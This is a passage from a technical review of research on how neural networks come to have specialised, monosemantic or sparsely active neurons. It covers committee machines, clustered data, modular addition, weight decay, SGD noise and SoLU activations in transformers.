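Similar features take longer to separate. *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* (Inoue, Park and Okada, 2002) shows that gradient descent stays on the plateau longer when the teacher's weight vectors are correlated. Natural gradient descent, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the network's output, avoids the plateau when the learning rate is very low. When a student trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples, specialisation also depends on the size of the set. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, 1998) shows that specialisation begins only above a critical number of examples, gradually with two hidden neurons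 and abruptly with three or more.

If the student has fewer neurons than the teacher, specialisation is incomplete. For three student neurons and four teacher neurons, Saad and Solla's approximate formulas give each student neuron an overlap of about 0.93 with the teacher neuron it matches best, 0.03 with each of the two that the other student neurons match, and 0.31 with the fourth. All three student neurons therefore carry part of the fourth teacher neuron's feature, which makes them slightly polysemantic.

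### Clustered data

In the teacher-student case, every feature matters on every input. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) studies features that matter only on some inputs. The data fall into K clusters, and the number the network must predict depends on a different direction in each cluster. The network never receives the cluster labels.

The first experiment had 25 clusters and 60 inputs. Inputs 1 to 25 indicated the cluster. In cluster c, input c was close to 1 and the other 24 were close to 0, with noise of standard deviation 0.125. Inputs 26 to 50 were independent random numbers with standard deviation 1, and the target in cluster c was a function of input 25 + c alone. This function was a quadratic, a cubic, a sine or tanh, depending on the cluster. The last ten inputs were irrelevant. The networks had one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and trained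 on 500,000 examples.

Abedsoltan and colleagues gave each neuron two scores. The specialisation score concerns its incoming weights w. If μ_c is the mean of cluster c and v_c is the direction that matters there, both of length 1, the score is the largest value over all clusters of

√((w · μ_c)² + (w · v_c)²) / |w|

A neuron scores 1 if it has weights only on the two inputs that belong to one cluster. A neuron that divides its squared weight evenly between two clusters scores 0.71. Abedsoltan and colleagues count a neuron as specialised if it scores at least 0.9, which allows up to 19% of its squared weight to lie outside one cluster.

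The monosemanticity score divides a neuron's mean squared activation in its own cluster by the sum of its mean squared activations in all clusters. A neuron that is equally active in all 25 clusters scores 0.04, and one that is active only in its own cluster scores 1. A specialised neuron counts as monosemantic if its score exceeds one half. This standard is lenient because nearly half of the neuron's activity can still come from other clusters.

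A neuron can have a perfect specialisation score and still be active in every cluster. One such ReLU neuron has a weight of 0.46 on its cluster's indicator, a weight of 0.89 on the input that matters in that cluster, and no bias. That input varies just as much in the other 24 clusters, so the neuron fires there too, and its monosemanticity score is only 0.08. If the weights are instead 0.95 and 0.31 and the bias is −0.8, the neuron rarely fires outside its own cluster, and its monosemanticity score is 0.96.

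The table shows the results for four activation functions. ReGLU and SwiGLU neurons each compute two weighted sums of the inputs, pass one of them (the gate) through a ReLU in ReGLU or a smoother function in SwiGLU, and multiply the results. For these neurons, both sets of weights had to align with the same cluster. "Active" neurons are the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the total importance. An ordinary neuron's importance is the size of its outgoing weight times the length of its incoming weight vector.

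| Activation function | Active neurons, 25 clusters | Specialised, share of active | Monosemantic, share of specialised | Specialised, 50 clusters | Monosemantic, 50 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 65.7% | 22.2% | 99.5% |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 45.7% | 74.6% | 65.4% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 95.6% | 75.3% | 99.2% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 71.8% | 39.9% | 68.9% |

Specialised neurons made up 15.7% of the active neurons in the ReLU network and 77.7% in the GELU network. But the ReLU network had nine times as many active neurons, so it contained more specialised neurons in total, about 610 compared with about 335. It also had many other neurons that contributed to its output without belonging to any one cluster.

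Chance doesn't explain these results. When Abedsoltan and colleagues randomly rotated each neuron's weights among the indicator inputs, and separately among the inputs that can matter for the target, almost no neuron reached 0.9.

The experiment with 50 clusters is the harder test because its features don't align with the inputs. The 50 cluster means lie in only 20 dimensions, and the 50 relevant directions lie in another 20, so many of them overlap. Specialised neurons still formed, and nearly all of them were monosemantic in the ReLU and ReGLU networks. This was also true when the target in each cluster depended on three directions instead of one. ReGLU probably does well because its gate can detect the cluster while its other sum measures the relevant direction, whereas a ReLU neuron has to do both with a single sum.

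These networks had far more neurons than clusters, so the experiments don't test what happens when neurons are scarce.

### Why one cluster wins

Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that neurons specialise in a simplified version of this problem. It has K clusters and 2K inputs, with one indicator and one relevant input per cluster. All inputs have noise of variance 1, so the clusters overlap heavily. The target in every cluster is the same cubic function of the relevant input, (t³ − 3t)/√6. The network has ReLU neurons without biases and is trained using the exact gradient for unlimited data. Its outgoing weights start at zero, and its incoming weights start in random directions with a tiny length ε.

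While the weights are tiny, the network's output is almost zero and its error is simply the target. Each neuron therefore learns as if the others didn't exist. What matters is how strongly its activation correlates with the target y:

Φ(w) = E[y · ReLU(w · x)]

where x is the input and w is the direction of the neuron's weights, scaled to length 1. The outgoing weight takes the sign of Φ. The incoming weights then turn in whichever direction makes the correlation stronger.

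For the cubic target, the correlation has an exact formula:

Φ(w) = −(1/(K√(12π))) Σ_c b_c exp(−b_c²/2) ρ_c³

Here b_c is the neuron's weight on the indicator of cluster c, and ρ_c is its weight on the input relevant to that cluster. Each term involves only one cluster, and all the squared weights add up to 1, so more weight on one cluster leaves less for the others. Because ρ_c is cubed, doubling the squared weight on a relevant input multiplies ρ_c³ by about 2.8, which makes it better to concentrate the weight on one cluster than to spread it across several.

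The correlation is strongest when a neuron puts all its weight on a single cluster, with about 0.46 on the indicator and 0.89 on the relevant input. The sum is then 0.29, leaving out signs and the factor in front. The best even split between two clusters puts 0.34 on each indicator and 0.62 on each relevant input, and the sum is only 0.15. The slope is zero at this split, so a neuron placed exactly there would stay. But shifting a little weight from one relevant input to the other strengthens the correlation, so the shift continues.

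Abedsoltan and colleagues show that every mixed point where the slope is zero is unstable in this way, provided the neuron's correlation there has the same sign as its outgoing weight. There are finitely many such points, and a random start has zero probability of leading to one. The disturbance from the other neurons is at most proportional to mε². So for any required precision, there is a time by which each neuron points into one cluster's plane to that precision, if ε is small enough.

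The theorem covers the beginning of training, before the network has fitted the target, and the specialisation it describes doesn't make the neurons monosemantic. The weights of 0.46 and 0.89, for example, belong to the neuron described above with a score of 0.08. By symmetry, half of the neurons end up with a negative weight on their cluster's indicator, so they are less active in their own cluster than in others. Selective neurons like those in the experiments need something more, such as a negative bias.

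The proof also depends on the cubic target. The following calculation, which isn't in the paper, replaces that target with the relevant input itself. The correlation then becomes (1/K) Σ ρ_c P(b_c), where P(b_c) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below b_c. With 25 clusters, the sum is 2.5 if the weight is spread evenly over all the relevant inputs, but only 0.6 if it is all on the best single cluster, so all neurons would at first turn towards the same average direction or its opposite.

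The plateau in Saad and Solla's networks forms this way because their S-shaped function is nearly linear for small inputs. Nine of the 25 clusters in the first experiment had a sine or tanh target, which is also partly linear. Some of the specialisation in those clusters probably happened after the network had learned the average.

### How many neurons cover every cluster

Under the theorem, each neuron is equally likely to settle on any cluster, and its choice doesn't depend on the others. Some clusters may therefore get several neurons and others none, much like the collisions that arise when random starting weights assign features to neurons. The probability that at least one cluster has no neuron is at most K e^(−m/K). To keep it below a chosen value η, it is enough to have

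m ≥ K log(K/η)

where log is the natural logarithm. For 25 clusters and a 1% risk, this means 196 neurons, or about eight per cluster. With only 25 neurons, nine clusters would on average have none.

In the teacher-student network, three student neurons reliably divided three features among themselves. When one neuron began to reproduce a feature, less of the error due to that feature remained for the others. The theorem leaves out this interaction, so a trained network may need fewer neurons than the formula requires.

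### Learning from fewer examples

Specialised neurons may also help a network learn from less data. Abedsoltan and colleagues compared their networks with the Recursive Feature Machine, a method that learns which directions in the input matter but uses the same directions for all inputs. With one or two clusters, they performed about equally well. With more clusters, the Recursive Feature Machine lost most of its advantage over a similar method that learns no directions, while the neural networks did better than both. With enough data, the networks performed nearly as well as a version of the machine that was given the true clusters and learned separate directions for each.

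A single set of directions fails because each cluster requires a different set. The relevant directions are equally important when averaged over all clusters, so the average can't be used to choose among them.

A second theorem quantifies this advantage when the indicators identify the clusters without noise. As the number of clusters K grows, a suitable network's error goes to zero if the number of examples grows at least as fast as K⁷. The Recursive Feature Machine's error does not go to zero, no matter which fixed power of K the number of examples grows as, even if the machine receives the true average importance of each direction. For 25 clusters, K⁷ is about 6 billion, far more examples than the experiments needed.

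This theorem is limited evidence that neurons specialise. It concerns the network that fits the training data best within a limit on the size of its weights. The proof shows that a network of specialised neurons would fit well, but not that gradient descent finds it or that the best-fitting network is specialised. Abedsoltan and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis, under different assumptions, in which an ordinary network failed to detect clusters that a mixture-of-experts network found.

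### One frequency per neuron

Networks that learn modular addition show a similar kind of competition. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by p. With p = 23, for example, 15 + 10 gives 2. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons on all pairs of numbers. Each number has its own input, so a neuron has 23 incoming weights, one per number. After training, these weights follow a cosine wave:

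weight for number j = α cos(2πkj/p + φ)

Each neuron has a single frequency k, a whole number from 1 to 11. Its 23 outgoing weights follow a wave of the same frequency, with a phase of 2φ. A single neuron gives a noisy signal for the right answer, because its wave peaks at the correct sum but also produces unrelated terms. These terms largely cancel when the network adds up the outputs of neurons with many phases and all 11 frequencies.

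At the start, a neuron's random weights contain all 11 frequencies. He and colleagues analysed how they compete in a network that squares its neurons' inputs instead of applying a ReLU. While the weights are small, each frequency grows independently of the others:

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D  and  dβ/dt = pα² cos D

where α and β are the sizes of the frequency's wave in the incoming and outgoing weights, and D measures how far the outgoing phase is from 2φ. Training also pulls D towards zero. The frequency that starts with the largest waves and the best-aligned phases wins.

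The lead grows because the wave in each layer grows at a rate that depends on the size of the wave in the other layer. Suppose two frequencies are perfectly aligned and α is √2 times β for both, so that β grows at the rate 2pβ². If one starts at β = 0.012 and the other at 0.010, the second is only at 0.057 when the first reaches 1.2, so a lead of 20% has become a ratio of 21 to 1. If both frequencies grew at the same constant percentage rate, the lead would stay at 20%.

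ReLU networks keep small traces of other frequencies, mostly multiples of the main one. When He and colleagues trained on only three quarters of the pairs, the neurons at first carried noisier mixtures of frequencies, and weight decay later removed the losing ones.

The frequencies are independent because of the task. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trace this independence to the statistics of the training data that drive the early gradients. In modular addition, raising one of the numbers by 1 raises the answer by 1, wrapping round at p, so these statistics have the form of cyclic shifts. Shifting a wave doesn't change its frequency, so the gradient for one frequency hardly affects the others. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), which extends the result to more general kinds of modular addition,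 every neuron again settled on a single frequency, and the frequencies were almost evenly distributed among the neurons.

*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that, under several natural training procedures, a network with only one neuron need not end up with a single frequency. Training on modular addition therefore does not automatically produce single-frequency neurons. The theories that predict them assume wide networks or small, suitably chosen starting weights.

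If each frequency counts as a feature, these neurons are monosemantic, but each feature is spread across many neurons. With 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, each frequency occupies about 47 neurons, and the network uses their different phases to cancel the noise. In this task, competition within a neuron determines what it responds to, but nothing concentrates a frequency in fewer neurons.

### The starting weights

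Both theories of competition assume small starting weights. With larger weights, the network's output is not close to zero at the start, so neurons do not learn independently. Abedsoltan and colleagues also used incoming weights about a thousand times smaller than a common default in their main experiments, so their results may not apply to networks with starting weights of ordinary size.

The balance between layers' weights also affects whether neurons specialise. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee et al., 2025) studies whether one neuron takes over a feature or several share it. In a linear network with very small learning steps, the square of a neuron's outgoing weight minus the squared length of its incoming weights stays constant during training. The larger this difference, the faster the neuron learns. If one neuron finishes learning a feature before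 another has properly begun, no error is left for the second to correct.

Suppose two linear neurons learn the same feature, with incoming weights of zero and outgoing weights of 0.5 and 0.05. Each neuron's incoming weights grow at a rate proportional to its outgoing weight, and its outgoing weight grows at a rate proportional to its incoming weights. The ratio of the two neurons' contributions to the output therefore stays at 100 to 1, and the first neuron ends up supplying 99% of the output. If both outgoing weights start at 0.5, each neuron supplies half. The starting weights fix each neuron's share because the linear network has no instability to magnify a small difference.

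Jarvis and colleagues found a similar pattern in nonlinear networks with two student neurons and one teacher neuron. The inequality between the two outgoing weights affected specialisation more than anything else they varied, although the overall size of the weights also mattered. An earlier study had concluded that networks with S-shaped activation functions specialise and ReLU networks don't. By choosing the starting weights, Jarvis and colleagues made a ReLU network specialise and kept a network with an S-shaped activation function from specialising.

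Large and unequal outgoing weights at the start of training can favour specialisation, while large incoming weights work against it. According to studies that Jarvis and colleagues cite, large incoming weights push a network towards lazy learning, in which the weights move little from their random starting values. The neurons then keep most of the random mixtures they began with.

Jarvis and colleagues found consistent results in a more practical network. They trained variational autoencoders on images of simple 3D scenes, multiplying the starting weights in the encoder's earlier layers by a factor g and those in its last layer by 1/g. Smaller values of g gave better disentanglement scores with very similar reconstruction errors. They show a latent unit that controlled one property of the scene at g = 0.3 and one that mixed several at g = 2. Variational autoencoders already favour certain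 axes because their noise is independent across units, so this test doesn't show that the starting weights would have the same effect in an ordinary network.

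## Weight decay and gradient noise as hidden sparsity penalties

In the modular addition networks, weight decay removed the frequencies that had lost the competition inside each neuron. This penalty on squared weights also acts between neurons, and there it works like an ℓ1 penalty, even though the loss has no absolute value term. Choosing training examples at random at each step can have a similar effect, at least in simple networks.

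### Why squared weights act like absolute values

Consider a ReLU neuron with incoming weights w, counting its bias as one of them, and one outgoing weight a. Doubling w and halving a leaves the neuron's contribution to the output unchanged, because ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z). But it does change the neuron's share of the weight penalty, which is

(a² + |w|²)/2 = |a||w| + (|a| − |w|)²/2

Rescaling doesn't change |a||w|, so the penalty (|a|² + |w|²)/2 is lowest when |a| = |w|, where it equals |a||w|. For example, the penalty is 8.5 when a = 4 and |w| = 1. Rescaling to a = 2 and |w| = 2 lowers it to 4 without changing what the neuron contributes to the network's output.

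Gradient descent finds this balance without help. When the steps are very small, the error gradient leaves a² − |w|² constant, as in the linear networks of Jarvis and colleagues, while weight decay shrinks the difference exponentially. At a minimum, the loss is therefore

error + λ Σ_k |a_k||w_k|

with one term per neuron. If there are several outputs, |a_k| is the length of the vector of outgoing weights. Each neuron pays in proportion to its total contribution, so a small neuron survives only if enlarging it lowers the error by more than λ per unit of contribution. Unlike an ℓ1 penalty on activations, this one charges a neuron the same however often it fires.

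### Fewer distinct neurons, but not simpler ones

Ten identical neurons that each make a tenth of the contribution incur the same weight decay penalty as one neuron that makes all of it. Weight decay therefore limits the number of distinct neurons but not the number of copies of each. In *Feature Learning in L_2-regularized DNNs*, Jacot, Hongler and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 42 images of the digits 7, 8 and 9. The 50 neurons in each hidden layer lined up along about three directions, and a single neuron could replace each aligned group.

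They also proved that, with N training examples, a network with N(N + 1) neurons per hidden layer can reach any local minimum that a wider ReLU network can reach under weight decay. This is because the loss depends on a layer only through two numbers for each pair of examples: the inner product of the layer's responses before the ReLU, and the same product after it. Including each example paired with itself, there are N(N + 1) such numbers. This list is a sum of contributions from individual neurons, and by a classical theorem of geometry, such a sum can always be written with no more terms than the list has entries.

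For 1,000 examples the limit is about a million neurons, which is not sparse, but in practice far fewer were enough. When Jacot and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits, the lowest loss they could reach stopped improving once the networks were about 10 neurons wide, though they couldn't be sure that training had found the global minimum.

One constructed dataset needs about N² neurons, and it also shows that weight decay has little to do with meaning. Each of the N inputs activates its own input line, and the inputs form two equal groups. The target for an input is N/2 on its own output, 1 on every output of the other group, and 0 elsewhere. The best network has N²/4 distinct neurons, each of which responds to two inputs, one from each group.

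With N = 4, that means four neurons that respond to two inputs each. Four monosemantic neurons, one per input, would fit the targets just as well, but their penalty would be 9.8 instead of 8. The polysemantic neurons have the lower penalty because inputs from different groups share part of their targets, so weight decay favors them here.

Weight decay, like the squared penalty on activity, has no preferred axes of its own, so any preference for single neurons has to come through the ReLU.

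These results describe the minima, but Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* that training itself can lead to few distinct neurons. They analysed two-layer ReLU networks of unlimited width, trained with weight decay and a little random noise in every update. As the noise fades, the incoming weights point in at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups. The theorem assumes that the distribution of neurons converges. For ten points in a plane, no three of them on a line, P is 46, so at most 91 directions remain however many neurons there are. Stronger weight decay flattens the learned function but doesn't change this bound.

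In high dimensions, the limit is too loose to be much use. For 1,000 points in general position in 100 dimensions, it exceeds 10¹⁰⁰. The proof does show that no two surviving directions divide the training examples in the same way, so the neurons differ from each other. But any one of them may still be active on examples that have nothing in common.

### One neuron per input

Most of the theory of gradient noise uses a simpler model, the diagonal linear network, in which hidden neuron j receives only input j:

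output = Σ_j u_j v_j x_j

The network computes a weighted sum of its inputs with coefficients β_j = u_jv_j. If there are more inputs than training examples, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and researchers ask whether training leads to one with few nonzero coefficients. Each input already has its own neuron, so the model can show a network dropping features it doesn't need, but not gathering a spread-out feature onto one neuron.

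Weight decay on u and v is an ℓ1 penalty on β here, by the same identity as before. But the network can favour sparse solutions even without weight decay, as Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023) recount in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*. Let every u_j start at √2 α and every v_j at zero. With very small steps, each coefficient then changes at the rate

dβ_j/dt = −2√(β_j² + α⁴) · g_j

where g_j is the slope of the error with respect to β_j. If α is 0.1, a coefficient at zero moves at 0.02 times its slope, and one that has reached 1 moves at twice its slope, a hundred times as fast. Coefficients that get ahead can do most of the fitting before the others have moved. Woodworth and colleagues proved in 2020 that as α approaches zero, training selects the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Large starting weights instead select the one with the smallest sum of squares,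 which usually spreads the work over many inputs.

Training from tiny weights is very slow, however, so this can't be the whole explanation for networks that start at ordinary sizes.

### Mini-batches as noisy labels

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a few random examples instead of the whole training set. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2023) starts by showing that, for squared error, an SGD step on one example out of N is exactly the same as a step on all N examples with altered labels. The chosen example gets a label that makes its error N times as large, and every other example gets the network's current output as its label, so its error is zero.

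The alterations average to zero over the random choice, so they act as label noise, with variance proportional to the training loss. A network that fits every label perfectly has no gradient noise, so the noise can shape the solution only while the loss stays well above zero.

Large steps can keep the loss from approaching zero by making gradient descent bounce from side to side in a valley indefinitely. If the valley is shaped like a parabola, gradient descent either settles at the bottom or bounces out, depending on the step size, but other shapes allow sustained bouncing. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved this for a model that predicts xθ² when the right value of θ is 1. If every input x is 1 and the step size is 1.1, θ ends up alternating between about 0.81 and 1.12. Their theorem also covers random inputs for a range of step sizes.

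During such a plateau, gradient noise can still shrink the weights, even if it averages to zero. In a diagonal linear network, let z_j be the step size times the slope g_j on the current batch. One step changes u_j to u_j − z_jv_j and v_j to v_j − z_ju_j, which multiplies the sum u_j + v_j by 1 − z_j and the difference u_j − v_j by 1 + z_j. If noise makes z_j 0.5 and −0.5 equally often, each pair of opposite steps multiplies both the sum and the difference by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Twenty steps reduce them to about 6% of their original size and the coefficient β_j to about 0.3%.

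The error gradient restores the coefficients needed to fit the data, but nothing restores the others. In 2022, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues proved for a closely related continuous process that the unneeded coefficients decay exponentially while the needed ones fluctuate near their correct values. Lowering the step size then lets the network settle on the sparse solution.

Andriushchenko and colleagues trained a network with 200 inputs, 20 of which mattered, on 80 examples. While the steps were large, the loss stayed near 0.03, but the number of nonzero coefficients kept falling. Networks that stayed on this plateau longer made better predictions on new data.

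### The conjecture for deep networks

In a deep network, the SGD noise on each weight is proportional to how strongly that weight affects the outputs on the training examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that the noise shrinks this influence wherever fitting the data doesn't require it. A ReLU neuron's outgoing weights affect the outputs in proportion to its activation, and its incoming weights affect them only on examples where it is active. Reducing both effects would make the neuron fire on as few examples as possible. The error gradient tends to align neurons that are active on the same examples. Nobody has proved that SGD does this in deep networks, so the evidence is experimental.

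The experiments used no weight decay. They measured a "feature sparsity coefficient", the average share of a layer's neurons that are active on a training example. Neurons whose activations have a correlation of at least 0.95 count as one. Despite the name, a lower coefficient means a sparser layer.

The largest networks were DenseNets, image classifiers with about 100 layers, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The coefficient near the output was typically 50 to 60% after training with small steps and 10 to 20% with large ones. It kept falling as long as the steps stayed large. In the basic setting on CIFAR-100, the error on new images was about 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones. The paper does not settle whether sparser features caused the better predictions.

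The coefficient falls when fewer neurons are active, which favors single-neuron features, but also when active neurons are near-copies of each other, which means features are spread over several neurons. Suppose 40 of a layer's 100 neurons are active on each image, in ten groups of four near-copies. The coefficient is 10%, the same as with ten active neurons and no copies, but each feature occupies four neurons. The comparison with small steps also exaggerates the benefit of large ones. With small steps, the early and middle layers stayed close to their random starting weights, so part of the gap exists because those networks mostly didn't learn features.

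### Large steps can also work against sparsity

Large steps without gradient noise often lead to less sparse solutions. When Even and colleagues trained diagonal linear networks on 20 examples with 30 inputs each, only three of which affected the output, larger steps improved the predictions of SGD but worsened those of gradient descent on the full training set.

They proved that a network trained with finite steps behaves roughly as if each coefficient had its own starting scale α_j, which is smaller the larger its slopes have been during training. When these scales are small, training approximately minimises

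Σ_j ln(1/α_j) |β_j|

This is an ℓ1 penalty with a different weight for each coefficient. In full-batch training, the large slopes tend to fall on the coefficients needed to fit the data. If the scale of one such coefficient drops from 0.1 to 0.01 while the others stay the same, its penalty doubles, and a denser solution may then have a lower total penalty. Random batches spread the slopes more evenly across the coefficients, so the penalties rise together.

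Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *Mind the Drift*, identified a second effect of large steps, which builds up while a slope keeps the same sign and cancels once the weights bounce back and forth. It can push the weights towards or away from the sparse solution. In an example with three inputs, full-batch training came closer to the sparse solution with a step size of 0.3 than with 0.4, where the weights kept bouncing.

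A harder test had 768 inputs, four of which mattered, and only 48 examples. With large initial steps, neither full-batch training nor SGD recovered the four coefficients accurately. A modified update rule, which shifts the extra penalty onto coefficients with small slopes, did much better. So SGD with large steps doesn't reliably find sparse solutions, even in the model where the theory is strongest.

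Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, studied slightly richer networks, which were linear and fully connected, and deliberately added random errors to the labels. They proved that this noise makes the outgoing weights oscillate, which gradually shrinks the incoming weights. This moves the network out of lazy learning, and its neurons then begin to align with the correct solution.

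Randomly flipping 5 to 20% of the labels while training a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10 raised its accuracy on new images by about 1.5 percentage points. The network also kept more of its accuracy when its smallest weights were deleted, which is evidence about weight sparsity but not about features. In the linear networks of the proof, the noise couldn't have produced single-neuron features, because SGD favors the neuron axes no more than full-batch gradient descent does.

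### Few active neurons in ordinary transformers

Transformers trained in the usual way have sparse activity. Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, counted active neurons in the feed-forward layers of transformers with ReLUs. On average, an input activated 3.0% of these neurons in T5-Base, a language model, and 6.3% in ViT-B/16, an image classifier, compared with about 50% before training. Each of these layers has 3,072 neurons, so 3% is about 92.

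In the first layer of T5, every neuron fired on some inputs, so dead neurons didn't explain the sparsity. But about 93.5% of the neurons fired on fewer than one input in ten. Wider networks had a smaller percentage of active neurons, though more active neurons in total.

Li and colleagues then removed possible causes of sparsity from the image classifier's training data. With entirely random labels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. The same was true when they replaced the photographs with random pixels. They also trained on an endless supply of random images with random labels, so that the network could neither find a pattern nor memorise the examples. Between 10 and 20% of neurons in the middle layers were then active, more than in the other two experiments but still far below the initial 50%.

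In the last experiment, most neurons became inactive even though there was nothing to learn. A low share of active neurons is therefore not evidence that the active ones carry recognisable features.

Li and colleagues suspected that training causes the sparsity, and proved a result about its first step. Before training, the outgoing weights are random and unrelated to the labels, so an active neuron adds only noise to the output. For squared error, the average slope of the loss with respect to an active neuron's activation is the activation times the mean squared length of its outgoing weights. This is positive, so gradient descent initially lowers the activations of active neurons. The argument no longer holds once the outgoing weights have learned anything about the labels.

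### Flat minima

A later explanation tries to account for sparsity throughout training by linking it to flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. SGD tends to leave sharp minima because of its noise and large steps. When a ReLU neuron is inactive on an example, small changes to its incoming weights have no effect, so silencing neurons is one way to make a minimum flatter. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proposed this link, and *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* has since expressed it as an equation.

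On an example with layer input x, an active neuron's incoming weights have a gradient of squared length |x|²g², where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's activation. An inactive neuron's gradient is zero. Adding up the neurons and dividing gives, on average,

number of active neurons = (total squared gradient) / (|x|²g²)

with the denominator averaged over active neurons. For cross-entropy loss, the numerator equals a measure of curvature that the paper calls augmented flatness, though higher values mean a sharper loss.

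The equation is a theorem, but it holds throughout training, including at the random start when half the neurons are active, so it can't by itself explain why fewer are active later. The paper's evidence for the decline comes from measurements in ViT-Base. The numerator rose during training, so the loss became sharper by this measure, and activity became sparser only because the denominator rose faster. This is weak support for the idea that a search for flatness silences neurons.

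Another of its experiments used activation functions designed with a flat stretch where the output is constant but not zero. After training, at least 70% of neurons in most deep layers sat on this flat stretch, while at least 70% of activations in most layers were nonzero. Training seems to favour neurons that don't respond to small changes in their input, which with a ReLU are the neurons that output zero.

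Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, found that flatness and weight decay can have opposite effects. They proved that in two-layer ReLU networks, a flat minimum limits a weighted version of the sum Σ|a_k||w_k|. One factor multiplying each neuron's term is the square of the share of examples on which the neuron fires. Going from half the examples to 1% makes this factor 2,500 times smaller, so a neuron that rarely fires can have large weights with almost no loss of flatness. Weight decay would penalize those weights in full, however rarely the neuron fires.

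In one experiment, networks with 2,048 neurons were trained on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. With large steps and no weight decay, each neuron ended up active on at most 10% of the examples, with large weights. With small steps and weight decay, all the neurons stayed active and their weights stayed small. Because step size and weight decay both changed between the two runs, their effects can't be separated. The target, a single linear function, also contained no rare features for the sparsely active neurons to detect, and these neurons mostly fitted the noise in the labels.

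## Making few neurons active in language models

Like T5, newer language models often leave most of their feed-forward neurons inactive on any given token. *BitSparse* (2026) reports the inactive share for two models that use a squared ReLU activation. It rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82% in a 162-million-parameter transformer, and it averages 92.7% in the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H. Researchers have tried to increase this share, some to make neurons easier to interpret and others to make models faster, but not all of them checked what the remaining active neurons respond to.

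### SoLU

A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a strongly active neuron has no effect on its neighbours. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, designed an activation function, SoLU, that makes neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in a layer. The softmax gives neuron k the share exp(x_k) / Σ_j exp(x_j), and the neuron's activation is its input times this share. The shares add up to 1, so when one neuron's share rises, the combined share of the others falls.

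With four neurons, SoLU turns the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), so the two weaker activations fall nearly to zero. SoLU also weakens features that are spread across several neurons. It turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but it turns (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of the same length, into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is about a quarter as long as the first output. A network can therefore send a stronger signal to the next layer by putting it on one neuron.

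Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the loss in performance was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues found that with an extra layer normalisation after the SoLU, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

To measure interpretability, evaluators spent one or two minutes per neuron looking at the text that made it fire most strongly. They marked a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. They judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each came from. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the interpretable share was about 35% with the ordinary activation function and 60% with SoLU. The interpretable neurons included one for text in base64 (an encoding that looks like random letters and digits) and one each for the word "die"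 in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

In the 64-layer model the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the largest model's neurons may represent ideas too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes, but they don't know. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation and no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two, so the competition between neurons explains only part of the gain.

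### What the normalisation let back in

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying every activation by the same number makes no difference to the result. The denominator of the softmax is such a number, which means that

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The division that suppresses spread-out features therefore changes the activations a researcher reads before the normalisation, but not what the next layer receives. For example, SoLU turns the inputs (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0) into (0.88, 0.88, 0, 0) and (0.055, 0.055, 0, 0). The second output is close to zero, yet the normalisation turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1). So a network can keep features spread over several neurons, as long as no neuron fires strongly on the same token.

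Elhage and colleagues looked for such hidden features by comparing weak and strong activations before and after the normalisation. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. After the normalisation, the weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to the description. The check was informal and not blind, but it agrees with the performance results, because the models recovered their lost performance just when the normalisation made hidden features possible.

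In a later note on the paper, Elhage and colleagues became more pessimistic about their measure. A neuron can have one meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly, and the evaluators saw only the strong firings. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore good evidence that SoLU makes strong activations easier to read, but weak evidence that it makes neurons monosemantic.

### An ℓ1 penalty on feed-forward layers

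In the toy autoencoder, an ℓ1 penalty on activations moves each feature onto one neuron. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) applied such a penalty to models with ReGLU neurons and 0.5 to 2 billion parameters. The penalty was the average absolute activation times a coefficient, added to the usual loss.

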